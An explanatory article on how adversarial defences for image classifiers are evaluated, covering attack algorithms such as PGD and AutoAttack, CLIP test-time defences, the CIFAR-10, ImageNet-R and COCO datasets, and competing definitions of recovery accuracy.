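# Evaluating adversarial defences on ImageNet-R, CIFAR-10 and COCO

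## How is an adversarial defence tested?

An adversarial defence is a method for keeping an image model accurate on images that someone has deliberately altered to make it fail. The alterations can be too faint for a person to notice, and they work even on models that classify ordinary photographs very well. Researchers test a defence by altering labelled images with an attack algorithm, running the defended model on them and counting the correct answers. That count depends heavily on how much the attacker may change each image, how well the algorithm searches for alterations that make the model fail, and what the attacker knows about the defence.

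### Adversarial examples and budgets

To a computer an image x is a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, running from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (full). A classifier f gives every possible label c a score and answers with the highest-scoring label. If y is the correct label, an adversarial example is an altered image x + δ such that

argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

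In words, the model answers wrongly even though the change δ is no larger than the perturbation budget ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition for its public leaderboard of robust classifiers, with budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same. Most researchers also require that the model classified the original image correctly, though *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that papers differ on this.

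The two common measures of the size of δ are the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 200 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and an attacker changes these values to 128, 60 and 200. The changes are 8, −4 and 0, so the ℓ∞ size is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the ℓ2 size is √(64 + 16)/255, or about 0.035.

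The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes of a change are nearly equal when it affects one pixel, but they can differ widely when it affects a whole image. An ℓ∞ limit therefore allows faint noise everywhere, while an ℓ2 limit allows a few strong marks. For example, a CIFAR-10 photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If the attacker moves every value by 8/255, the ℓ∞ size is 0.031 and the ℓ2 size is about 1.74. If the attacker instead moves a single value by half its range, the ℓ2 size is 0.5, which is the ℓ2 budget RobustBench sets for CIFAR-10, but the ℓ∞ size is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

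For ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Papers on the model CLIP often use only 1/255, a single step on the colour scale. Fu and Zhang (2026) report in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* that this is enough to make an undefended CLIP's predictions collapse. These limits don't describe real attackers very well, since real attackers don't have to keep their changes within a norm. Carlini and colleagues defend the limits because a model that cannot resist even small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail in practice, although one that resists them may still fail.

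### How the attacks find a change

An attacker who can see inside a model can use the machinery that trained it. Training relies on a loss L, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label little probability, and on the gradient of that loss, which shows how to adjust the model's weights θ to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the image. It shows, for each colour value, whether an increase or a decrease would push the loss up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes one step in that direction:

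x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The attack moves every colour value up or down by the full budget. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain why such small changes matter. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, moving each input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that is about 96m. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even 1/255 shifts the score by about 590m. On this account, deep networks are close enough to linear for the attack to work.

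Where a network does curve, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to what happens a little way off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test. Its update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

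where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any value that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. Take a colour value that starts at 120, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. Four steps upward bring it to 128. A fifth would make it 130, and the projection puts it back to 128. Mądry and colleagues begin from a random point within the budget, so that separate runs explore different routes. "PGD-10" in a results table means ten such steps.

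"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports CIFAR-10 results for a network trained to resist attack. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, it scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% against PGD with twenty. Testing only with FGSM, which takes a single step, would have overstated the network's robustness by ten points. The error can be far larger. Networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets learned to resist those examples but showed no robustness to PGD. The paper also discusses an earlier one that tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same flat grey, and no classifier can get 70% of those right.

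Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the search round. Instead of fixing a budget and raising the loss, their attack looks for the smallest change that makes the model choose a particular wrong label t. It minimises

‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ),

where g is the gap between the best score of any other label and the score of t, and counts as zero once t is ahead. If the constant c is too small, the search hardly leaves the original image. If it is too large, the search rushes to the wrong label and ends up with a bigger change than it needed. The attack therefore tries many values of c by binary search. Carlini and Wagner aimed it at defensive distillation, a defence whose reported effect was to cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%, and succeeded on every image. The label "CW" in later tables can stand for something cheaper, however. Mądry and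 colleagues use it for PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss in place of the usual one, at a fixed budget.

PGD has weaknesses of its own. A step size that suits one model may suit another badly. The usual loss, cross-entropy, also goes flat when a model is extremely confident: the computed gradient rounds to zero, and the attack has nowhere to go. A model can bring this about merely by multiplying all its scores by a large constant, which changes none of its answers. To remove such accidents, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks with fixed settings into a package called AutoAttack:

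- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method with a loss that multiplying the scores cannot flatten, aimed in turn at nine wrong labels;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into a wrong label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and proceeds by random search, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

AutoAttack runs each of its four attacks only on the images the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones, and an image counts as correct only if the model withstands all four. This per-image worst case can be a much harsher test than any one attack. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests scored 89.48% against the first attack and 0% against the second. Another scored 20.44% against Square Attack, the most damaging single attack on it, and 18.50% against the whole set, because different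 attacks succeeded on different images. For all but one of 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points.

Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a different change within the budget might fool the model on an image where the attack failed. Checking every possible change is computationally infeasible for networks of practical size.

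### Two families of defence

Adversarial training builds resistance into the model's weights. Mądry and colleagues state it as a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part is the attack, in which the trainer runs PGD on each batch of training images. The outer part is the training, in which the trainer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. With the seven PGD steps used on CIFAR-10, every training image needs seven extra gradient computations each time it comes up. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered test images after normal training, but 87.3% after adversarial training.

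A test-time defence acts when the model is in use, without changing how it is trained. Many of these defences use purification, which cleans the image, or the model's internal representation of it, before the model gives its answer. In one version, a generative model makes the altered image more like the images it was trained on. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation when the generator is a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise in many small steps.

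Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 defends CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP was trained on images paired with text and has no fixed list of labels. To classify an image, it uses one network to convert the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network to do the same for one sentence per candidate label, such as "A photo of a dog." CLIP then computes the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and each sentence's embedding, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, and picks the label with the highest similarity. A softmax function turns the similarities into probabilities.

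This is zero-shot classification, in which a user can change the labels by rewriting the sentences, without any training. The best original CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly without using any of that dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images. On ImageNet, the "photo of a" template raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare label, and averaging 80 templates added another 3.5, so papers that use different prompts start from different clean accuracies.

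PGD can attack CLIP like any other classifier, using the similarities in place of the scores f(x)_c. The stakes are somewhat higher because many retrieval, detection and segmentation systems reuse the same image encoder, as Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReACT-CLIP*. They sort existing test-time defences for CLIP by what each one adjusts. Some tune the text prompts for each incoming image, some counterattack by adding another small change to the image, meant to undo the attacker's, and others correct the image's embedding directly.

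ReACT-CLIP corrects an image's embedding, using the fact that attacked images react to random noise differently from clean ones. It adds weak noise to the image and measures how far the embedding moves, then does the same with strong noise. The relative increase in movement from weak to strong noise tends to be larger for more heavily attacked images. The defence uses that increase to set a noise level for each image, averages the embeddings of several copies with noise at that level, and moves the original embedding towards the average and past it. It skips the correction if a separate check suggests the image is clean, since an unnecessary correction can make a right answer wrong.

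*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) detects attacks by editing one layer of CLIP so that attacked images produce a strong response in a direction the defender has chosen, while clean images produce little. When the response passes a threshold, the defence adds its own small change to the image in three gradient steps. Two steps move the image's representation away from where the attack left it, and one moves it towards the region that clean images occupy.

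### What the attacker knows

A defence's score can vary widely with how much the attacker knows. The least informed attacker has no access to the model's weights. Such an attacker usually either crafts the altered image on a substitute model and hopes that it transfers to the target, or sends the target many queries and adjusts the image according to the replies (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024, *RobustBlack*). Transfer is often weak. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% against seven-step PGD on its own weights, 64.2% when the altered images came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, almost its clean accuracy, when they came from a copy with ordinary training.

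An attacker at the middle level knows the model completely but not the defence around it. This is the common setting for test-time defences of CLIP. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) justifies it on the grounds that CLIP's weights are public while companies deploy such defences privately. Malik and colleagues likewise generate their attacks on plain CLIP before the defence acts. They call the attacker "white-box", which many readers will take to mean full knowledge, although here the attacker has full knowledge of the model only.

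At the highest level, the attacker knows both the model and the defence, and can design an adaptive attack against the two together. Carlini and colleagues regard this as the only setting worth much. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public, and they call success against an attacker unaware of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum". The argument that a defence can be deployed privately does not really answer them, because the code for ReACT-CLIP is public and an attacker who can download CLIP can download that too. Many defences that withstood standard attacks have failed against attacks designed for them.

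Attacker knowledge also affects how to interpret a result that looks impressive. A larger attack budget should normally lower accuracy, but Malik and colleagues report about 60% average robust accuracy over 12 datasets at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255. This may be because the defence adapts well to each image, as they argue, but the same result could occur if the attacker uses the extra budget to attack plain CLIP rather than the defended system.

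RobustBench, a standard tool, cannot easily close the gap. It excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop during inference, because AutoAttack can overestimate their robustness. This rules out both ReACT-CLIP, which uses random noise, and *Backdoor as Probe*, which runs an optimisation loop.

### A typical experiment

Researchers first choose the images. For small datasets they may use the whole test set, as Croce and Hein did with CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they often use a sample. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, reports its robust models' accuracy on 1,000 randomly drawn validation images. When accuracy is near 50%, chance can shift the result from a sample of that size by about three percentage points either way, which is more than the difference between many competing defences.

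Researchers next choose the model and the attack. Wang and colleagues used a medium-sized CLIP model, the prompt "a photo of {}" and 16 datasets, including CIFAR-10. Their main attack was PGD with ten steps at 1/255. They also report results for "AutoAttack", but they ran only one of its four attacks, the targeted version of PGD, with 50 steps. This is a weaker test than the full AutoAttack.

Some defences have settings that were chosen using one of the test datasets. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images, attacked with ten-step PGD at 1/255, to estimate how an attack changes CLIP's internal activity. Their main test uses the same attack at the same strength, and ImageNet is one of its 16 datasets. Malik and colleagues calibrated their correction on Caltech256, which is also one of their 12 test datasets. In both cases, results on the other datasets are a fairer measure of how the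 defence handles unfamiliar images.

Then comes the measuring. The researchers run the undefended model, the new defence and several rival defences on the clean images and again on the attacked ones, and enter two accuracies for each dataset. Wang and colleagues report that average robust accuracy rose from 1.0% for undefended CLIP to 52.3% with their defence. Fu and Zhang compiled a table of the usual form, with a small CLIP model and PGD-10 at 1/255. These are their figures for two of the nine datasets, Food101 (dishes) and Caltech101 (everyday objects):

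| Method | Food101 clean | Food101 robust | Caltech101 clean | Caltech101 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 83.9% | 0.7% | 85.7% | 14.7% |
| TeCoA (adversarial training) | 30.0% | 13.9% | 71.7% | 55.5% |
| FARE (adversarial training) | 55.3% | 11.7% | 81.0% | 50.7% |
| TTC (test-time counterattack) | 82.2% | 57.8% | 86.5% | 65.8% |
| COLA (test-time correction of embeddings) | 84.5% | 63.8% | 88.1% | 75.3% |

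The test-time defences score highest in every column, but the comparison is probably uneven. TeCoA and FARE change only the model's weights, so an attacker who runs PGD on the model is already attacking the defence. TTC and COLA apply a correction afterwards, and Fu and Zhang's attack formula targets CLIP's own similarity scores, with no term for a later correction. If the attack didn't account for that correction, the defences in the lower two rows faced an easier test than the two above them.

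## What do the three datasets contain?

CIFAR-10, ImageNet-R and COCO contain images without adversarial changes, with labels written or checked by people. The evaluator makes the adversarial examples from the test images for a particular model and budget, so two groups that report accuracy on "attacked CIFAR-10" have usually tested on different altered images. The datasets' creators had other purposes in mind, and their choices about what to collect affect what a defence's score means.

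### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky created it while training generative models on Tiny Images for *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (2009). Tiny Images is a collection of 80 million pictures that researchers at MIT and NYU had gathered by typing English nouns into search engines and shrinking the results. Each picture's only label was the search term that had found it, which was often wrong. Krizhevsky needed reliable labels to test whether his models had learned anything useful for recognising objects, so he paid students to go through the pictures for each class and remove the mislabelled ones.

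The students kept a picture if the class name was a likely answer to "What is in this picture?" and the picture had only one prominent object. The instructions allowed odd viewpoints, cluttered backgrounds and fairly photorealistic drawings with some internal texture, but not line drawings or cartoons. After checking the labels and removing duplicates, Krizhevsky put 5,000 randomly chosen images from each class into the training set and the remaining 1,000 per class, or 10,000 in all, into the test set.

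CIFAR-10's ten classes are mostly easy to tell apart. For example, neither "automobile" nor "truck" includes pickup trucks, which would have made the two classes harder to distinguish. One of Krizhevsky's classifiers often misclassified cats as dogs but seldom misclassified an animal as a vehicle. An attacker has only nine wrong labels to aim for, and most of them are for things that look very different from the correct class.

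Tiny Images is no longer available. Its creators retracted it because image collections from the web may contain sensitive information, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* page. CIFAR-10 is still widely used.

### ImageNet-R

ImageNet-R, short for ImageNet-Renditions, has 30,000 pictures of objects from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The objects appear in forms such as paintings, cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos, sculptures and toys. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced the dataset to study distribution shift. Image classifiers rely heavily on texture, whereas people recognise a line drawing of a scene about as quickly as a photograph. A plush lobster has a lobster's shape but not its texture, so it tests whether a classifier has learned the shape.

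The test works because ImageNet, the usual training set, consists mainly of photographs. The instructions to its annotators were "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Hendrycks and colleagues collected the kinds of images these instructions excluded. They searched mainly on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, combining class names with words for styles, as in "lighthouse cartoon". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then selected the images that showed the named class, and graduate students checked by hand that each remaining image had one correct label. The dataset also includes line drawings from an earlier collection, excluding mirrored duplicates, completely black images and an incorrectly collected "pirate ship" class.

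ImageNet-R uses only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for several reasons. Some objects rarely appear in art, so renditions of radiators were harder to find than renditions of strawberries. A few ImageNet classes, such as triceratops, already contained many renditions. With all 1,000 classes, annotators would also have had to distinguish drawings of Norwich terriers from drawings of Norfolk terriers. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted errors on ImageNet-R to be glaring. They only partly succeeded, since the final list includes both toy and standard poodles, and both whippets and Italian greyhounds.

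*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a dissertation by one of ImageNet-R's creators, lists distribution shift and adversarial examples as separate topics within robustness and uses ImageNet-R to study distribution shift. The dataset was not designed to test deliberate attacks. Running PGD on ImageNet-R combines the two problems, because the model has to recognise an unfamiliar kind of picture that someone has also altered to mislead it.

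In ImageNet-R experiments, "clean" images can be either unattacked renditions or ordinary photographs. A CIFAR-10 experiment compares each attacked photograph with the same photograph before the attack. An ImageNet-R experiment can do the same with each rendition, but there is no matching photograph of the object in a painting or tattoo. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which treats the change of style itself as the attack, uses ImageNet-200 as its clean baseline, meaning the photographs in ImageNet's validation set that belong to the same 200 classes. Models usually do much better on these photographs than on unattacked renditions, so a drop in accuracy measured from ImageNet-200 includes the effect of the style as well as any effect of an attack.

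ImageNet-R is a test set with no training images, but some researchers split it into training and test portions. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) lists 24,000 training images and 6,000 test images. A model trained on those 24,000 images has already learned from renditions, so its score on the other 6,000 is a much weaker measure of how well it performs under a shift away from photographs.

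ImageNet-R also contains some natural photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) used automatic classifiers to separate natural photographs from renditions in several popular datasets, and listed ImageNet-R among those with at least 5% of images from the wrong group. For ImageNet-R, that would be at least 1,500 photographs. They probably raise scores a little, since most models classify natural photographs best.

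The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, wrongly describes ImageNet-R as containing only images that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, got wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues, who created ImageNet-R, describe no such filter, and their own ResNet-50 classified about 36% of the images correctly. The catalogue entry seems to describe ImageNet-A instead, a separate set of unaltered images chosen because they are difficult for ResNet-50.

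### A different dataset with the same name

In the same year, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, gave the name ImageNet-R to a different collection, made up of images that are hard to attack.

The dataset contains 15,554 images from 604 ImageNet classes. They were selected in two steps from about 1,000 recent Flickr images for each ImageNet class. The first step kept the 434,337 images that three standard classifiers all labelled correctly. The second attacked each of those images using PGD with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255) and kept the ones that all three classifiers still labelled correctly.

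Confusing the two datasets could seriously mislead a reader, because the renditions are harder than ordinary ImageNet photographs even without an attack, whereas Pestana and colleagues chose images that are easy to classify and found that defences score unusually well on them. The quickest way to tell which dataset a paper used is the number of images, which is 30,000 for the renditions and 15,554 for the attack-resistant images.

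### COCO

COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a collection of 328,000 images for training and testing systems that find objects in everyday scenes. Lin, Maire and colleagues introduced it in *Microsoft COCO* (2014). They argued that existing systems did fairly well on pictures with one large object in the middle but struggled when objects were small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. To find busier scenes, they searched Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", because a search for "dog" alone tends to return portraits of dogs.

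COCO images contain an average of 7.7 labelled objects from 3.5 categories, and only 10% of the images have objects from a single category. For CIFAR-10, by contrast, students rejected any picture with two equally prominent objects.

Labelling COCO took more than 70,000 hours of work on Mechanical Turk. Eight workers looked at each image to decide which categories were present, and eight marked the individual objects. One worker then traced the outline of each object, and several others judged whether the outline was good enough. The bounding box that a detection system has to predict is the tightest rectangle around this outline. Lin and colleagues chose 91 categories that a four-year-old would recognise, but the 2014 release covers only 80 of them.

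The captions came from a separate effort. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang et al., 2015) collected five for each image. Writers were asked to describe the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, without giving people names or guessing what had happened before or would happen next. For 5,000 of the test images, the paper collected 40 captions each, because many automatic scores agree better with human judgement when there are more captions to compare against.

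COCO's 2014 release has 82,783 training images, 40,504 validation images and 40,775 test images. The organisers keep the test annotations private and score submissions on their own server. The usual attacks need the correct answer, so in practice anyone testing a defence needs images with public annotations. Most captioning papers already use such images, following Karpathy and colleagues' division of the data, according to the survey *From Show to Tell* (2021).

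### Chance accuracy

The table compares the three datasets as an evaluator would use them. The budgets are limits under the ℓ∞ norm.

| Dataset | Task | Chance accuracy | Image size | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Choose one of 10 labels | 10% | 32 × 32 | 8/255, or often 1/255 for CLIP |
| ImageNet-R | Choose one of 200 labels | 0.5% | Varies; models often resize to 224 × 224 | No separate standard; 4/255 for ImageNet models and 1/255 for CLIP are natural choices |
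| COCO | Find and box objects, or write a caption | No single figure | Varies | No single standard |

The 0.5% accuracy from random guessing on ImageNet-R assumes that the model chooses only among the dataset's 200 classes. A standard ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* restricts predictions to the 200 classes. Removing the other 800 can raise but not lower accuracy on unattacked images, and it leaves an attacker fewer labels to aim for, so results with and without the restriction are not comparable.

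COCO has no equivalent figure for random guessing because a caption or a set of boxes isn't chosen from a short list. A model that named one of the 80 categories at random would name something in the picture about 4% of the time, but this task is easier than the ones researchers normally set.

A successful attack can push a model's accuracy below chance, even to 0%. A useless model can also look robust. One that answers "frog" to every CIFAR-10 image scores exactly 10% under any attack with any budget, because its answer never changes. A robust accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 is therefore no better than chance, while the same figure on ImageNet-R is twenty times chance.

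### The same budget at different image sizes

The total change that an ℓ∞ budget allows depends on the number of colour values, which is n = 3wh for an image of width w and height h. If the attacker changes every one by the full ε, the ℓ2 size of the change is

√(n · ε²) = ε√n.

At ε = 8/255, the largest possible ℓ2 change is 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 12.2 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The table also gives values for other budgets and for a 640 by 480 image, as an example of a larger scene.

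| Image size | Colour values | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 1.74 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1.52 | 6.09 | 12.17 |
| 640 × 480 | 921,600 | 3.76 | 15.06 | 30.12 |

A change seven times as large in ℓ2 terms doesn't look seven times as strong, because the image's ℓ2 size grows too. For example, a plain grey image with every colour value at 0.5 has an ℓ2 size of about 27.7 at 32 by 32 pixels and 194 at 224 by 224. In both cases, the largest change at 8/255 is about 6.3% of the image's ℓ2 size.

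The larger image does give the attacker 49 times as many values to alter, and the attacker can choose a direction for each. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the same ε shifts the score 49 times as far if the average weight is the same. Halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255, as RobustBench does between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, would offset only a small part of that increase. However, real networks may well give each pixel of a large image less weight, so we cannot use this calculation to predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

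Budgets set in the ℓ2 norm need the opposite adjustment. RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 allows a change of about 2.3/255 to every value if the attacker spreads it evenly. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same budget allows about 0.33/255 per value, so an evaluator would have to raise it to 3.5 to allow the same change.

Resizing can make even two CIFAR-10 results hard to compare. CLIP models commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so an evaluator has to enlarge each CIFAR-10 image first. An attacker who alters the enlarged copy can change 49 times as many values as one who alters the original, and a paper could describe either attack as "CIFAR-10 at 1/255".

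## What does recovery accuracy measure?

"Recovery accuracy" has no standard definition. Researchers use the phrase, and close relatives such as "defence recovery", for at least four quantities, and one experiment can give a different figure for each. In that experiment the researcher runs an undefended model on clean images, runs it again on attacked copies of those images, and then runs the defended model on the attacked copies. Call the three accuracies C (clean), A (attacked) and D (defended). "Recovery accuracy" can then mean:

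- robust accuracy, which is just D;
- the restored share: of the images that the attack turned from right to wrong, the share that the defence turns back to right;
- the points gained over no defence, D − A;
- normalised recovery, (D − A) / (C − A), the share of the lost accuracy that the defence wins back.

### One hundred invented images

Suppose an undefended model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and an attack then fools it on 60 of those 80. The researcher purifies all 100 attacked images and runs the model again, with these results:

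| Images | Number | Right after attack and defence |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first, still right under attack | 20 | 17 |
| Right at first, wrong under attack | 60 | 42 |
| Wrong from the start | 20 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 60 |

Robust accuracy is 60%. The restored share is 42/60, or 70%. The gain is 60 − 20 = 40 points, and normalised recovery is 40/60, or 0.67. A paper could report any of these four figures as the defence's "recovery" without an arithmetic error.

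Normalised recovery is lower than the restored share because it also takes in the other 40 images. The defence spoiled three images on which the attack had failed, and it happened to correct one that the model had got wrong from the start. If the attack fools the model on F images, and the defence spoils L and newly corrects G, then

normalised recovery = restored share + (G − L) / F,

which here is 0.70 + (1 − 3)/60 = 0.67. This assumes that the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, which should seldom happen when it is pushing the model away from the correct label.

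Robust accuracy is the only one of the four measures that doesn't depend on how badly the undefended model did. Suppose a stronger attack fools the undefended model on all 80 images, while the defended model still gets 60 right. Robust accuracy stays at 60%, but the gain rises from 40 to 60 points and normalised recovery from 0.67 to 0.75, only because the undefended model did worse.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, gave the restored share an exact form, although they weren't testing a defence. They printed attacked images, photographed the prints with a phone and checked whether the photographs still fooled the classifier. They called the share that no longer did so the destruction rate:

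d = Σ c(x) · [1 − c(x′)] · c(T(x′)) / Σ c(x) · [1 − c(x′)].

Here x is a clean image, x′ is its attacked copy and T is the transformation then applied to the copy. The function c equals 1 if the model gives the correct label and 0 if it doesn't. The product in the denominator is 1 only for an image that the model got right before the attack and wrong after it, so the sum counts only those images. When a purification method replaces the printer and camera, d is the restored share. Computing d requires the result for each image, whereas the other three measures need only the accuracies in a results table.

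### Attack success rate

Many papers report the same experiment as an attack success rate, which also has competing definitions. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the number of images that the model classified correctly before the attack. In the invented example, the success rate against the undefended model is then 60/80, or 75%. Djilani and colleagues instead count every image on which the attack changes the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. If the attack also moved 10 of the 20 initially wrong images from one wrong label to another, their rate would be 70/100, or 70%. Subtracting the accuracy under attack from 100% gives 80%, which counts the model's 20 original mistakes as successful attacks.

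These rates are the same when the model classifies every clean image correctly. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) set out three definitions of an adversarial example that can lead to such differences. Depending on the definition, the model's answer for the altered image must differ from its answer for the original, from the original's correct label, or from the altered image's correct label. They point out that these definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes are small. The definitions can diverge on a dataset such as ImageNet-R, where a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies most of the images before any attack.

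With initially correct images as the denominator, accuracy under attack follows directly from the success rate:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

For the undefended model above, that is 80% × 0.25 = 20%. The same relation holds for a defended model if both terms on the right are for that model. A defence can therefore be poor even if the attack's success rate is low. If one defended model has a clean accuracy of 60% and an attack succeeds on 10% of the images the model classifies correctly, its robust accuracy is 54%. Another with a clean accuracy of 80% has a higher robust accuracy, 56%, even though the attack's success rate is three times as high, at 30%.

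### Normalised recovery in the F3 study

*Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested a purification method for models that answer questions about images. F3 adds random noise to a copy of an attacked image and records how the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the image) changes. The model usually still answers incorrectly when given the noisy copy, but its attention pattern is closer to the one for the clean image. F3 therefore alters the attacked image further to move the model's attention towards the noisy copy's pattern.

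The main tests used the InstructBLIP model and 1,000 image-question pairs. The scoring accepts several answers to one question, such as "streetlight" and "light pole", so the results are average scores, not percentages of images classified correctly. The undefended model scored 75.95 on clean images. The table shows the results under three attacks with F3 at its strongest setting. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

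| Attack | No defence | With F3 | Points gained | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 27.17 | 64.28 | 37.11 | 0.76 |
| AutoAttack | 15.66 | 60.80 | 45.14 | 0.75 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 24.88 | 54.74 | 29.86 | 0.58 |

For PGD the calculation is (64.28 − 27.17) / (75.95 − 27.17) = 37.11/48.78. For AutoAttack it is 45.14/60.29.

Which attack F3 appears to handle best depends on the measure. Its final score is higher under PGD, but it gains eight more points under AutoAttack, which lowered the undefended model's score more. Normalised recovery adjusts for these different starting points and is nearly equal for the two attacks. The gap between 0.76 and 0.75 amounts to about half a point of score, too little to rank them. Normalised recovery is clearly lower under Carlini and Wagner's attack, at 0.58. That attack left the undefended model with almost the same score as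 PGD did, so the starting point cannot explain why F3 recovered so much less.

The study also reports attack success rates, which count any change in the model's answer as a success. PGD changed 86.5% of answers but removed only 64% of the clean score, and AutoAttack changed 99.5% of answers but removed only 79% of the score. An answer can change and still earn credit, so subtracting these success rates from 100% would make the undefended model look weaker than it was.

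F3 also lowers the score on clean images, from 75.95 to 63.26 at the same setting. The defended model scored 64.28 under PGD, about a point higher than on clean images. The defence itself could therefore cause almost all the loss that remains under PGD after the recovery of 0.76. F3 can change a colour value by up to 32/255, four times the attacker's limit.

It therefore matters whether C is the clean accuracy of the undefended or the defended model. Zhang, Xie and colleagues also compared F3 with DiffPure, which purifies images with a diffusion model, on questions about ImageNet photographs. The undefended model scored 81.5% on clean images and 23.8% under Carlini and Wagner's attack.

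| Defence | Clean, defended | Attacked, defended | Recovery from undefended clean score | Recovery from defended clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.3% | 59.9% | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| F3 | 72.8% | 65.1% | 0.72 | 0.84 |

F3 is better on both kinds of image, and it also has higher normalised recovery when C is the undefended clean score. When C is the defended clean score, DiffPure has higher normalised recovery, because it lowers the clean score so much that there is less to recover. The undefended score is the better baseline because a defence shouldn't be able to improve its recovery by making the model worse on clean images.

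### Values below 0 and above 1

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to agents that control simulated robots from camera images, replacing accuracy with the agent's task score. A recovery of 0 means the defence did not change the attacked score, and 1 means it restored the clean score.

A negative value means the defended model did worse under attack than the undefended one. In the *ARB4WM* tests, adding random noise as a defence sometimes had this effect. Such noise doesn't target the attacker's changes, and it can hide details the agent needs. Balancing a pole on a cart had the lowest average recovery of the eight tasks used to test defences. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that smoothing and compression blur the thin pole, and an agent that misjudges its angle has little time to correct itself.

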